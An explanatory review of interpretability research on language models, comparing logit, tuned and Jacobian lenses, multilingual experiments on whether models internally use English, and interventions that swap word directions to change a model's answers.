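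### "Red" before "Mars"

The tuned lens has a different problem in the middle layers, where it can already show the model's final answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a two-step question with "Mars" as the intermediate concept and "red" as the answer. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" above it. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards.

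The lens's top words also tracked the next token on other prompts. On a protein sequence it gave the next letter, and on a poem and a face drawn in text characters it gave whitespace. The researchers describe the lens as "too good at its job". They say that early signals indicate what kind of token comes next, and the lens then returns the most likely token of that kind.

For the Mars question, this would mean that the state at layer 38 encodes that a colour is needed, and the lens returns "red" because it is a likely colour. The model may instead have already worked out the answer by then, and the readout would look the same. Questions of the same form with less common colours as answers would help to tell these two possibilities apart. If "red" still came first at layer 38, the lens would be returning a typical colour.

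Gurnee and colleagues were introducing a rival method and chose their six example prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so the examples alone cannot show how common the problem is. However, in the same paper's larger tests, the tuned lens also recovered known intermediate concepts less well than the other two lenses. The tuned lens best predicted the model's output at every depth, while the Jacobian lens predicted it worst through most of the network. How closely a lens matches the final prediction is therefore a poor way to choose one for finding intermediate concepts.

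"Mars" still appeared in the tuned lens at lower ranks in some layers, as did "nine", the intermediate value in an arithmetic problem. Searching further down the list can therefore recover some words that reading only the top one would miss. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) does this for two-step questions. It counts the intermediate entity as present if its first token is among the top 100 at any layer, at either of two positions. This test is less likely to miss an entity when other words rank above it, but it also gives an irrelevant word many more chances to qualify.

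### When training recovers real content

The best argument for the tuned lens is that its readouts sometimes contain correct information that the model's own output lacks. Belrose and colleagues gave models a classification task preceded by examples with wrong labels. In BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the readouts peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer, then fell to chance by the final layer, where the wrong examples had taken effect. A lens that only predicted the model's output on these prompts could not have been more accurate than that output, so the early states evidently contained some information about the right answer.

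*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes whose true next-token probabilities can be calculated exactly. Readouts from intermediate layers came closer to those probabilities than the model's final output did, although the tuned lens was trained only to match that output.

Averaging may explain part of this. Training pushes each readout towards the average of many final predictions, which is often more accurate than the individual predictions because their errors partly cancel. But averaging helps only if the right predictions are grouped together, so the hidden state must still contain information about which ones belong together. Both results support the claim that middle layers hold decodable information about possible outputs, but they do not show that the lens finds intermediate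 concepts such as "Mars".

Gupta and colleagues checked the tuned lens against an experiment that does not use it. They copied a hidden state from a sentiment question, with the possible answers "positive" and "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they copied the state at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but beyond a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this switch occurred near the layer where the valid options first filled the top places in the readout. The exception was Llama3-8B, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked near the top in the sentiment task. For the other three, the lens indicated fairly well when the model had narrowed its prediction to a set of possible answers.

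The tuned lens can also detect unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues altered prompts for Pythia-12B by adding instructions to print a wrong answer, then tried to detect the altered prompts from how the tuned lens's readouts changed across layers. This worked perfectly or nearly so on five of nine tasks, and better than the logit lens on most. But a method that used the hidden states of one middle layer directly did at least as well on nearly all of the tasks. The states clearly contained the information, but detecting it did not require projecting them onto vocabulary.

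*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* gives more direct support for recovered words. Mark Oskin trained small models whose internal units are meant to be easy to interpret. The learned map decoded the middle layers with at least 30% accuracy, four to seven times the accuracy of the raw output matrix. A constant correction is unlikely to explain this difference. "The" makes up only about 4% to 5% of English Wikipedia by Gupta and colleagues' count, so always guessing the most common word would be far less accurate than the learned map. The map must be using information about the particular text.

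Oskin also found an intermediate word. On the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completed with "worst", the learned map decoded the feed-forward output at layer 5 as "opposite", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. This seems to contradict the finding that a trained lens hides intermediate steps, but Oskin's method differed in two ways. He decoded the contributions of individual components, so a strong prediction elsewhere in the state could not outrank "opposite". He also fitted the map by ridge regression, a penalised form of linear regression, instead of training it to minimise KL divergence from the output.

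The example needs some caution because the chart shows each component at the position where its words looked most relevant, and the layer 3 list that includes "worst" also has "confusion", "highlight" and "frustration". All the results come from single training runs of one 12-layer design with 125 million parameters.

A count over many units is more informative. The raw output matrix decoded 38.7% of the model's feed-forward units to a recognisable category of words. The share rose to 65.3% when Oskin also counted units that were readable only with the learned map. In one middle layer, it rose from 15% to 73%. Some of the increase could come from giving each unit two chances to count as readable, but its concentration in the middle layers fits the view that the raw matrix missed many words because those layers represent them in different directions.

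About 35% of units remained unreadable with either method. Whether such failures mean that no word is there depends on what the learned map can correct. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that a tuned lens slightly reduced readability on four of six models, but its translators could only rescale each coordinate separately, not rotate the state. A lens that cannot undo a rotation will miss words that a full matrix might recover, so its failure seems to be weaker evidence that the words are absent. The paper takes the opposite view, calling this the more conservative test and treating a failure as a stronger negative result.

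## Multilingual experiments: English words in the middle of non-English tasks

When a model has to answer in Chinese, an English word in a middle layer cannot simply be an early view of the output. Multilingual tasks avoid a weakness of the GPT-2 examples, where most readable words were candidates for the next token. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe was the first experiment on whether a model uses English internally when the prompt contains none. They chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because a map trained to match the final Chinese prediction would tend to remove any English words from the middle layers' readouts.

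### English before Chinese in Llama-2

The experiment used Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. About 90% of their training text was English. Only 0.13% was Chinese, but that was still 2.6 billion of the two trillion training tokens.

Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts for three tasks. The translation prompts listed four words with their translations, for example from French to Chinese, and then a fifth word for the model to translate. The repetition prompts had the same layout, but the model had to copy the last word. The cloze prompts described something, such as a gift often found in gardens, and left a blank for its name.

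Readouts don't label tokens by language, and many tokens, such as "an", occur in several languages. The researchers therefore looked for Chinese words that are a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation, and found 139. For these words, the probability of Chinese at a given layer is the probability of the Chinese word's token, and the probability of English is the probability of its translation's token. They also tested German, French and Russian, where many of the words span several tokens. For these languages, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word, and left out words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

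On the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and spiked in the last five layers. For example, when the model translated French "fleur" into Chinese, the intermediate readouts gave "flower" before the final layer gave 花. The pattern was similar in all three model sizes, in the other languages, and in Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

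For the largest model translating into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues divide the layers into three phases. Entropy measures how widely a readout spreads its probability, and it is about 15 bits when the probability is spread evenly over 32,000 tokens.

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
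| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

They suggest that the first phase combines the input tokens into larger units, the second works with abstract concepts, and the third turns a concept into a word in the required language.

### Token energy

The third column of the table measures how closely a hidden state lines up with the vocabulary as a whole. If u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, then

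E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens s and t)

The numerator compares the state with every token, and the denominator compares the tokens with one another. A token energy of 100% would mean that the state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token. Because the cosines are squared, pointing away from a token counts as much as pointing towards it.

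Suppose the states in the four-token toy model have a third coordinate that no token uses, and take the state (1, −2, 11). Without normalisation, the readout still gives "dog" 75%, since the third coordinate does not affect any logit. The tokens are spread evenly over the first two coordinates, so E² is exactly the share of the state's squared length that lies in those two. That share is only 5/126, or 4%, and the token energy is its square root, 20%. Reducing the third coordinate to 7 raises the share to 9% and the token energy to 30%.

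In Llama-2 the token vectors span the whole space, so every direction involves some tokens and E² is only loosely comparable to a share. Its denominator also depends on how similar the token vectors are to one another. If they had a large shared offset, as those in the smallest GPT-Neo model do, token energy would be low for most states regardless of what the states encoded. With these caveats, the measure agrees with the decomposition of Claude's states, in which word directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variance.

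Token energy stayed nearly flat through the first 70 layers, while the readout changed from an almost uniform distribution to near certainty about an English word. So the readout can become confident without more of the state aligning with the vocabulary. Token energy reached only about 30% even in the last layers, where the model is certainly preparing a Chinese word, so a low value does not show that a layer is doing something other than choosing a word. The late rise does fit Wendler and colleagues' suggestion that the last layers discard information that is not needed to predict the next token.

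### Three explanations for the English words

The most literal explanation is that the model translates the problem into English, works on it in English, and translates the answer back. If so, the intermediate state should have the peculiarities of the English word. For example, English uses "spring" for both the season and the metal coil, which French calls "printemps" and "ressort". A model that turned both French words into "spring" would sometimes give the season when asked to translate "ressort" into Chinese. Later layers should also depend specifically on the direction for the English word.

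Wendler and colleagues prefer a second explanation, in which the middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no language, and its vector lies closer to the English token for the concept than to tokens in other languages. If so, states for the same concept should be interchangeable between languages, and an experimenter should be able to change the output language without changing the concept. "Flower" would then be the nearest label for the state, and the model would not have to use the word in its computation.

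The third explanation is that the output matrix may score English words highly whenever a state does not yet specify a language, because English words are far more frequent in the training text and are more often single tokens. This can explain why "flower" scores higher than 花, but not why the readout gives "flower" instead of some other English word. If this is right, the English lead should shrink for languages that have more training text or more single-token words.

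A modest preference for English can dominate a readout. If a state gives "flower" a logit of 12 and 花 a logit of 9, "flower" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as 花. With no other candidates, the readout would show about 95% English and 5% Chinese, although the state supports both words strongly.

The second and third explanations also overlap. If the middle layers represent neutral concepts, we still need to explain why English tokens are the nearest to them, and Wendler and colleagues attribute this to the model having seen so much more English in training. The tokenisation explanation leads to separate predictions.

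### Does tokenisation account for it?

In the Chinese translation and cloze tasks, the middle-layer readouts still gave the English word a higher probability than the Chinese word, even though both were single tokens. A lack of Chinese tokens therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

The repetition task seems to support a smaller role for tokenisation. Chinese rose together with English or faster than it, while English rose before German, French and Russian. Wendler and colleagues point out that all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. But their Estonian results do not fit this explanation, because only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token in Llama-2, yet Estonian overtook English in the intermediate layers on the repetition task, much as Chinese did.

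Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) ran a broader test in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, having four open models continue sentences freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin instead of producing one known word. For each word a model wrote, GPT-4o looked for an equivalent among the English words in the intermediate readouts and graded the best match from 1 to 5. The paper counted a word as first selected in English if its best match was a close synonym or exact translation, graded 4 or 5.

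The following table combines their results for Mandarin with their counts of how each model splits 64 Mandarin test words into tokens.

| Model | Main training languages | Average tokens per Mandarin test word | Single-token words out of 64 | Generated words with an English equivalent in the readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 1.41 | 50 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 3.52 | 0 | 69% |
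| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 1.80 | 35 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 1.47 | 47 | 41% |

The models' reliance on English follows the number of training languages much better than it follows tokenisation, although a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways cannot establish the cause. None of the test words is a single token in Mixtral's vocabulary, so a tokenisation effect should make Mixtral rely on English far more than Gemma, but the two were nearly equal. Gemma and Aya split Mandarin words about equally well, but their reliance on English differed by 30 percentage points. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models may rely on English more, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and relied on English less.

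The percentages are rough. The list of readout words that GPT-4o received for each word could contain a lot of noise. In an example from its instructions, the list for the Dutch word "waarop" ("on which") included "hicks", "mild" and "spiral" as well as "how", and "how" scored 4. The longer the list, the more likely it is to contain a passable match by chance. Some words, such as "water", are spelled the same in Dutch and English, so a readout cannot show which language they came from. Schut and colleagues marked the share of the results that such words could explain.

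### Content words and grammatical words

Across all the generated sentences, nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the readouts, but prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did in Aya and Llama. For example, when Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the readouts showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English word before "du" or "le".

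This is evidence against the strongest form of the translation theory, in which a model composes an English sentence and converts it word by word. If the model did that, English versions of the grammatical words would also appear in the middle-layer readouts. The evidence fits a model that selects content words in some shared form and supplies the output language's grammar separately. For example, French "le" depends on the noun's gender, which English "the" does not express.

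But the vocabulary explanation predicts the same contrast. "Le" and "du" are among the most frequent words in French, so their tokens are well trained and the model has less reason to go through English to produce them than to produce "soleil". Comparing rare and common French nouns would distinguish the two explanations, because nouns differ widely in frequency but not in grammatical role.

In one Dutch example, the readouts contained "growing" several tokens before Llama-3.1-70B wrote "kweken", the Dutch verb for growing plants. Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may plan some words in English ahead of time. An English word that appears this early is more interesting than a translation of the next word, but one example cannot show how often this happens.

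### Models trained on other languages

If English leads the readouts only because it dominates the training text, training on a different mixture of languages should change them. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, using 54 word-translation tasks in 13 languages. They compared Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a balanced mixture of 23 languages, with Llama 3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is a Llama-2 model with about 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary and further training on large amounts of Chinese text.

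When Llama 3.1 translated from English into Chinese, English was the most probable language in the readouts from almost all layers, and Chinese appeared only near the end. Aya's readouts gave noticeable probability to several languages from layer 20 to layer 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, but English was still the most probable. In Chinese-LLaMA, Chinese was the most probable language through most of the network.

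In this example, though, English is the source language and Chinese is the target, so an English readout could be a copy of the word in the prompt, and a Chinese one could be an early version of the answer. Across all tasks, the output language significantly affected the readouts for 12 of the 13 languages, and the input language did so for 7. The readouts therefore reflect the task as well as the model's training.

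Japanese is the only language in the example whose appearance the task does not explain. Its appearance fits the idea that the model represents a concept close to words in several languages better than the idea that it translates through English alone. Trinley and colleagues attribute it to the relatedness of Chinese and Japanese, but it could also come from the many characters the two writing systems share. The word lists limit the number of shared tokens, but a model may still give similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts.

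Chinese-LLaMA's readouts moved from English to Chinese, so English probably has no special role in this kind of model apart from its share of the training data. Schut and colleagues cite a study in which the readouts of models trained on Japanese similarly favoured Japanese. But Chinese-LLaMA's developers changed both the training text and the vocabulary, so it is unclear which change moved the readouts.

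*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) extended the comparison to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Qwen-3-8B always reasoned in English on English questions. Jinnai took Swallow, a version of Qwen-3-8B with further training on Japanese text, and trained it with a reward for reasoning in Japanese. The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese on every question, including English ones.

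Jinnai applied the logit lens at the first token of the reasoning and measured whether the top-ranked tokens were English. Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. Those two had similar readouts until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted towards English and CAT-Thinking shifted away from it. A similar mixture of languages in the middle layers can therefore precede reasoning in English or in another language, which fits the idea that late layers determine the output language.

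Jinnai calls this evidence suggestive rather than causal, and taking the readout at the first token weakens it further. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions for which the paper charts these results, CAT-Thinking began its reasoning 99.6% of the time with a stock sentence asking whether it was permitted to solve the problem. The readout at the first token therefore has little to do with the language of the reasoning that follows. The measure also cannot distinguish Japanese from Chinese. When Jinnai inspected individual tokens, many of those from Qwen-3 and Swallow were Chinese.

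### Latin letters that are not English

Latin-script tokens in a readout are not always English. *The Latin Substrate* studied transliteration, in which a model rewrites a word in another script without translating it. Llama-2-13B received the Malayalam word for "tiger", pronounced "kaduva", and had to write it in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In layers 20 to 40, the readouts showed the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters appeared.

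To measure how common this was, the study counted the steps in generating each word at which some fragment of the word's romanised spelling had a probability above 10%. It did this across about 130 words, five target scripts and five models. Romanised fragments appeared at a noticeable rate in the upper layers for all five scripts.

The fragments spell the sound of the Malayalam word, as the task requires, whereas a model that translated into English would produce "tiger". As in Wendler and colleagues' finding, a form common in the training text precedes a rarer one, but here the common form has no English meaning. This suggests that the readout shows whatever kind of token is both relevant to the task and well established in the vocabulary.

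Lens readouts can favour the Latin alphabet because of how a model tokenizes text. Llama-3's vocabulary splits Devanagari characters into byte-level pieces that are hard to interpret, so an observer would see readable Latin syllables among unreadable pieces of other scripts. *The Latin Substrate* used Llama-2-13B for its main illustration because that model has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Romanised fragments still came first in that model, so missing tokens are not the only cause.

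The study also looked for attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer, that affect whether the next token is in Latin or native script. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B Hindi prompts in Latin letters and replaced the output of five heads in late layers with those heads' output on the same prompts in Devanagari. When they did this at every generated token, the model answered in Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Doing it only at the first token changed 36% of the answers, and replacing five random heads changed none.

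In a separate experiment, the researchers took a vector representing the average difference between the two scripts and added it to every layer. This also switched the script while largely preserving the meaning. The written form of a model's answer thus depends partly on components that an experimenter can change without much effect on the content. The content must therefore be represented in a way that works with either script.

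### Moving a concept from one language to another

The most direct evidence for language-neutral concepts comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. In their first activation-patching experiment, they gave Llama-2-7B one prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 such pairs.

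Copying the state at layers 0 to 11 still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". Copying it at layers 12 to 16 produced "limone", Italian for "lemon", and copying it from about layer 16 onwards produced "libro", Italian for "book". The state at this position therefore receives the output language first and the concept a few layers later.

In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, English words start to become more probable in the readouts around the middle, at about the depth where the concept arrives. By then the state already encodes the instruction to answer in Chinese, since the model switched to Italian when Dumas and colleagues replaced the state at layer 12. So when the logit lens shows "flower", it gives the concept's English name but misses the information in the same state that makes the model answer in Chinese.

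The experiment does not show whether the model represents concepts independently of language. Dumas and colleagues contrast two hypotheses. In the first, a hidden state is roughly the sum of a concept vector and a language vector, so the states for "Buch" and "libro" contain the same vector for BOOK. In the second, concept and language are entangled, and the model needs a separate procedure to translate between each pair of languages.

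They distinguish the hypotheses by averaging states across languages. If h_i is the state for the same concept c in language i, the first hypothesis gives

(1/k) Σ h_i = c + (1/k) Σ l_i

where l_i is the language vector and k is the number of languages. The concept survives intact, and the language parts blur together. Under the second hypothesis the average would be an incoherent mixture of several language-specific codes, and translation should get worse.

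In one experiment, researchers ran five prompts about the same concept, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They averaged the states at the last token of each input word, layer by layer, and copied the averages to the matching position of a prompt that translated a different word from French to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for the copied concept, with a higher probability than when the states came from a single German prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not improve the result, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from using more examples. Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya-23-8B showed the same gain.

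Copying could account for part of this result. One of the five input words was Chinese, and so was the required answer. A fifth of the average came from a position that contained the answer, and the model might partly have copied it. But copying does not explain why the single German prompt, which contained no Chinese, already worked very well.

A second test by Dumas and colleagues avoids the problem. They copied averaged states into prompts for a dictionary definition, then compared the resulting definitions with real ones using a separate model that scores similarity of meaning. When the definitions were in English and the source prompts contained no English, the averaged states produced definitions about as good as those the language model wrote when it saw the English word itself. The states therefore contain enough meaning to describe the concept, not only a link to its translations.

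These experiments make it unlikely that Llama-2 has a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages. The translation test establishes that the languages share a code, but not whether that code is based on English. The prompts contained no English, but the model could have supplied it internally. If it converted "Buch", "libro" and the rest into the same English-based vector, the average would still contain that vector, and translation would work just as well. The words were also simple and mostly concrete. Dumas and colleagues note that concepts peculiar to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), may behave differently.

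### Why English steering vectors work best

Schut and colleagues dispute that the shared code is neutral, citing a steering experiment. They computed a topic vector for a word such as "animal" by comparing the model's states on sentences with and without the word. Adding this vector to the hidden states pushed the model to write about the topic, and a second vector pushed it towards the desired output language. They counted the intervention as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and remained coherent.

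Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked better than those from other languages, even the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language should work equally well.

The result counts against separate representations for each language, because if they were separate, an English vector would have little effect on Dutch text. It is weaker evidence against a language-neutral code. Suppose a state is the sum of a concept part, a language part and some error, and the error is larger in languages the model knows less well. Comparing sentences in the same language removes the language part but not the error. English would then give the most accurate estimate of the topic vector, even if the concept part were the same in every language.

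Averaging topic vectors from several non-English languages would help decide between these views. If the English advantage comes from smaller errors, averaging should reduce the errors in the other languages' vectors and bring their performance closer to that of English, or above it. Dumas and colleagues improved their results by averaging concept states, which makes this plausible, but their task was different.

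Schut and colleagues' remaining results are consistent with hidden states being the sum of a concept part and a language part. Topic vectors from different languages were fairly similar in the early middle layers, and part of the difference between them came from the language of the sentences. The researchers also mixed the hidden states for the same fact, such as the capital of Canada, in two languages. As they varied the proportions, the model generally kept giving the correct answer, and only the language of the answer changed. The model tended to answer in English, which they take as evidence of an English-centred representation space, although it could also reflect a preference for English in the last layers.

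The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find representations that several languages share and that lie closer to English than to other languages. They still disagree about whether this closeness to English affects the computation, or only the readout and the quality of the estimates.

An English readout cannot show whether the model is working in English, because the readout depends on the vocabulary as well as on the state. In the earlier example, a state gave "flower" 95% and 花 5%. If the English token were removed from the list and the probabilities recalculated, the same state would give 花 100%, and an observer would conclude that the model was working in Chinese, although nothing inside it had changed. The original readout shows only that the state distinguishes flowers from other things and that the English name scores highest among those available. For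 the models tested, the patching results support a shared representation of simple concepts, with separate information partly specifying the language and script of the answer. None of these experiments changed the direction for "flower" alone, so they do not show whether later layers use it.

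## Experiments that change the word directions inside a model

A readout cannot show whether later layers use a word's direction. Researchers can test this by changing the direction inside a running model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Questions with an unstated middle step suit this test well. For example, to answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model may first work out "spider". If replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from eight to six, the edit has done more than make the model say the inserted word.

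Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test with the logit lens in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*. They studied questions that require a model to combine facts, and traced most errors to intermediate results that the model got wrong or didn't use properly. The logit lens recovered such results from the middle layers. Patching along the decoded directions changed the answer, so the intermediate results had a causal role. They also found attention modules in these layers that were important for producing and using the intermediate results, and corrected some errors by editing those modules. Editing a whole module changes much more than one word direction, so the patching experiment is better evidence about word directions.

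### Finding a word's direction from its effects

The logit lens uses the same direction for "spider" at every layer, although models change how they store information between layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues find a separate direction for each layer. To do so, they calculate how a very small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final hidden state at the same or a later position t′. The result is a matrix called a Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of change in coordinate j of the layer-ℓ state.

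The Jacobian lens averages these matrices over positions and prompts, then applies the usual output step:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The word direction for a token is its row of W_U J_ℓ. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the direction the logit lens uses.

In the earlier toy example of a layer with its two coordinates swapped, the direction for "dog" becomes (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The tuned lens learns this correction by matching predictions, while the Jacobian lens computes it from the model's response to small changes, without training.

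Averaging over prompts separates a word from its consequences in one context. Suppose that a small push along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in each of four contexts. In only one of them, a question about legs, it also raises "eight" by 2. On that question alone, the direction looks more like "eight" than "spider". Averaged over all four, "spider" gains 1 and "eight" only 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting directions "verbalizable", meaning that they dispose the model to say a word if the occasion arises.

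The average over later positions includes words that the model would output only further on, which a measure restricted to the next token would miss. But the readouts were qualitatively similar when Gurnee and colleagues counted only the same position or only later ones.

They averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but averaging over ten was enough to outperform the logit and tuned lenses at recovering intermediate concepts. By default, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

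### How many word directions are active

The J-space is the set of all sums of a small number of these word directions with nonnegative weights. The J-space part of a hidden state is the vector in this set closest to it, and the non-J-space part is what remains after subtracting that vector.

Gurnee and colleagues used this decomposition to estimate how many word directions are active at once. They added directions until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a direction from a random set of the same size would. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was close to zero in the first third of the layers, then rose to a median of about 25. After subtracting the variance that random directions explain, these directions explain at most 10% of the variance.

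Twenty-five active directions do not necessarily represent 25 separate concepts. When the model read a list of animals beginning with "shark", the readout after that first word included "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". After a few items from one category, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the readouts, including words the model had not yet read. With lists of unrelated words, the readouts at any given point included only about six of the words already read, even when the researchers counted a word that appeared at any layer in the relevant range. The readout at a single layer included only one or two.

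A cluster of related words in the readout may therefore reflect one broader concept, such as sea animals. "Whale" could then appear even if the model does not represent whales specifically.

Most of the interventions use layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers simply show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues checked the lower boundary without using the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38 on their scale of 100, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model's processing does seem to change at that depth, but earlier layers may still hold content that the lens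 cannot decode.

### Exchanging two words

The main intervention exchanges the amounts of two word directions in a hidden state. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for the source word and the target word. The experimenter finds the pair of coefficients c that best reproduces the state from those two columns, reverses their order to get c′, and adds the difference:

h_new = h + V(c′ − c)

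For example, let "spider" have the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the hidden state be (2, 0, 5). The state contains 2 units of "spider", none of "ant", and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the amounts gives 2 units of "ant", or (1.2, 1.6, 0), plus the same remainder, so the new state is (1.2, 1.6, 5).

The original state contains no "ant", but its dot product with "ant" is 1.2 because the two directions overlap. Solving for the coefficients together avoids counting this overlap as a trace of "ant".

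Copying a whole hidden state from another prompt, as in the multilingual experiments, would also have replaced the 5. The exchange is much more specific, but it can leave other traces of spiders largely intact, such as the direction for "web" or directions that match no token. A failed exchange is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

### The three lenses on known intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six sets of prompts: two-step factual questions, associations, multilingual tasks, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and typos. For each prompt, they chose in advance a single-token intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and a position to look for it. For a range of k, they counted how often the concept was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, then combined the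 results into one score. A lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on the factual questions and associations, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the output was unlikely to return the concept.

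The researchers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept in two-step questions and measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. The researchers also used each lens's directions to exchange the concept for another. In all three Claude models they tested, the Jacobian lens's directions produced the corresponding new answer substantially more often. The exchange result is more informative because it requires the model to give one particular answer, while removing a direction can strongly disrupt the output even if that direction doesn't encode the right concept.

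Gurnee and colleagues designed both the lens and the prompt sets, though they have released the prompts. They found that the logit lens captures much of the same content as their lens in later layers. The two lenses' directions are nearly perpendicular at the start of the middle range, but their average cosine similarity rises to about 0.7 by layer 58. Li and colleagues' success with the logit lens is consistent with this overlap.

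### Changing what a model names

In the simplest swap experiments, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of an item from a category and then name it. Asked for a sport, Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer, and "Soccer" appeared in a late readout just before the answer. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside the model, it named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps reliably moved the new word towards the top of the model's output, even though the researchers had chosen words outside its ten most likely answers.

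The researchers also tried adding a word direction instead of exchanging two. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the prompt, and asked what it had detected. The model named the added concept in most trials. It did not say "lightning" elsewhere in the reply, so the direction did not simply make it say the word immediately.

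Neither experiment shows that word directions matter more than other parts of a concept's representation. To test whether they do, the researchers derived concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made of at most 16 word directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

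They then repeated the naming experiment with each part, scaling every change to the same size. Swapping along the J-space parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for the pure word directions.

Scaling the two parts to equal length enlarges the J-space part roughly fourfold relative to the remainder. This is because a part with 6.5% of a vector's squared length has about a quarter of its length, while the remainder has about 97%. The result therefore shows that a change of a given size affects the answer far more within the J-space. It does not show that the J-space part has more effect than the remainder at their natural sizes. The experiment on implanted thoughts partly addresses this question, since the remainder produced few correct reports there even at several times the strength.

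The remainder's small effect also seems to depend on word directions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the relevant word coordinates held at their original values throughout the later computation, the model could not convert the remainder back into words, and the remainder's effect on naming fell to zero.

### Changing a step in the reasoning

Word directions should do best on naming tasks. Two-step questions are a harder test because the model has to use the changed concept without saying it. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

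Gurnee and colleagues found similar effects on planning. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "coming fight". "Fight" was already in the readout at the start of that line. Replacing the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

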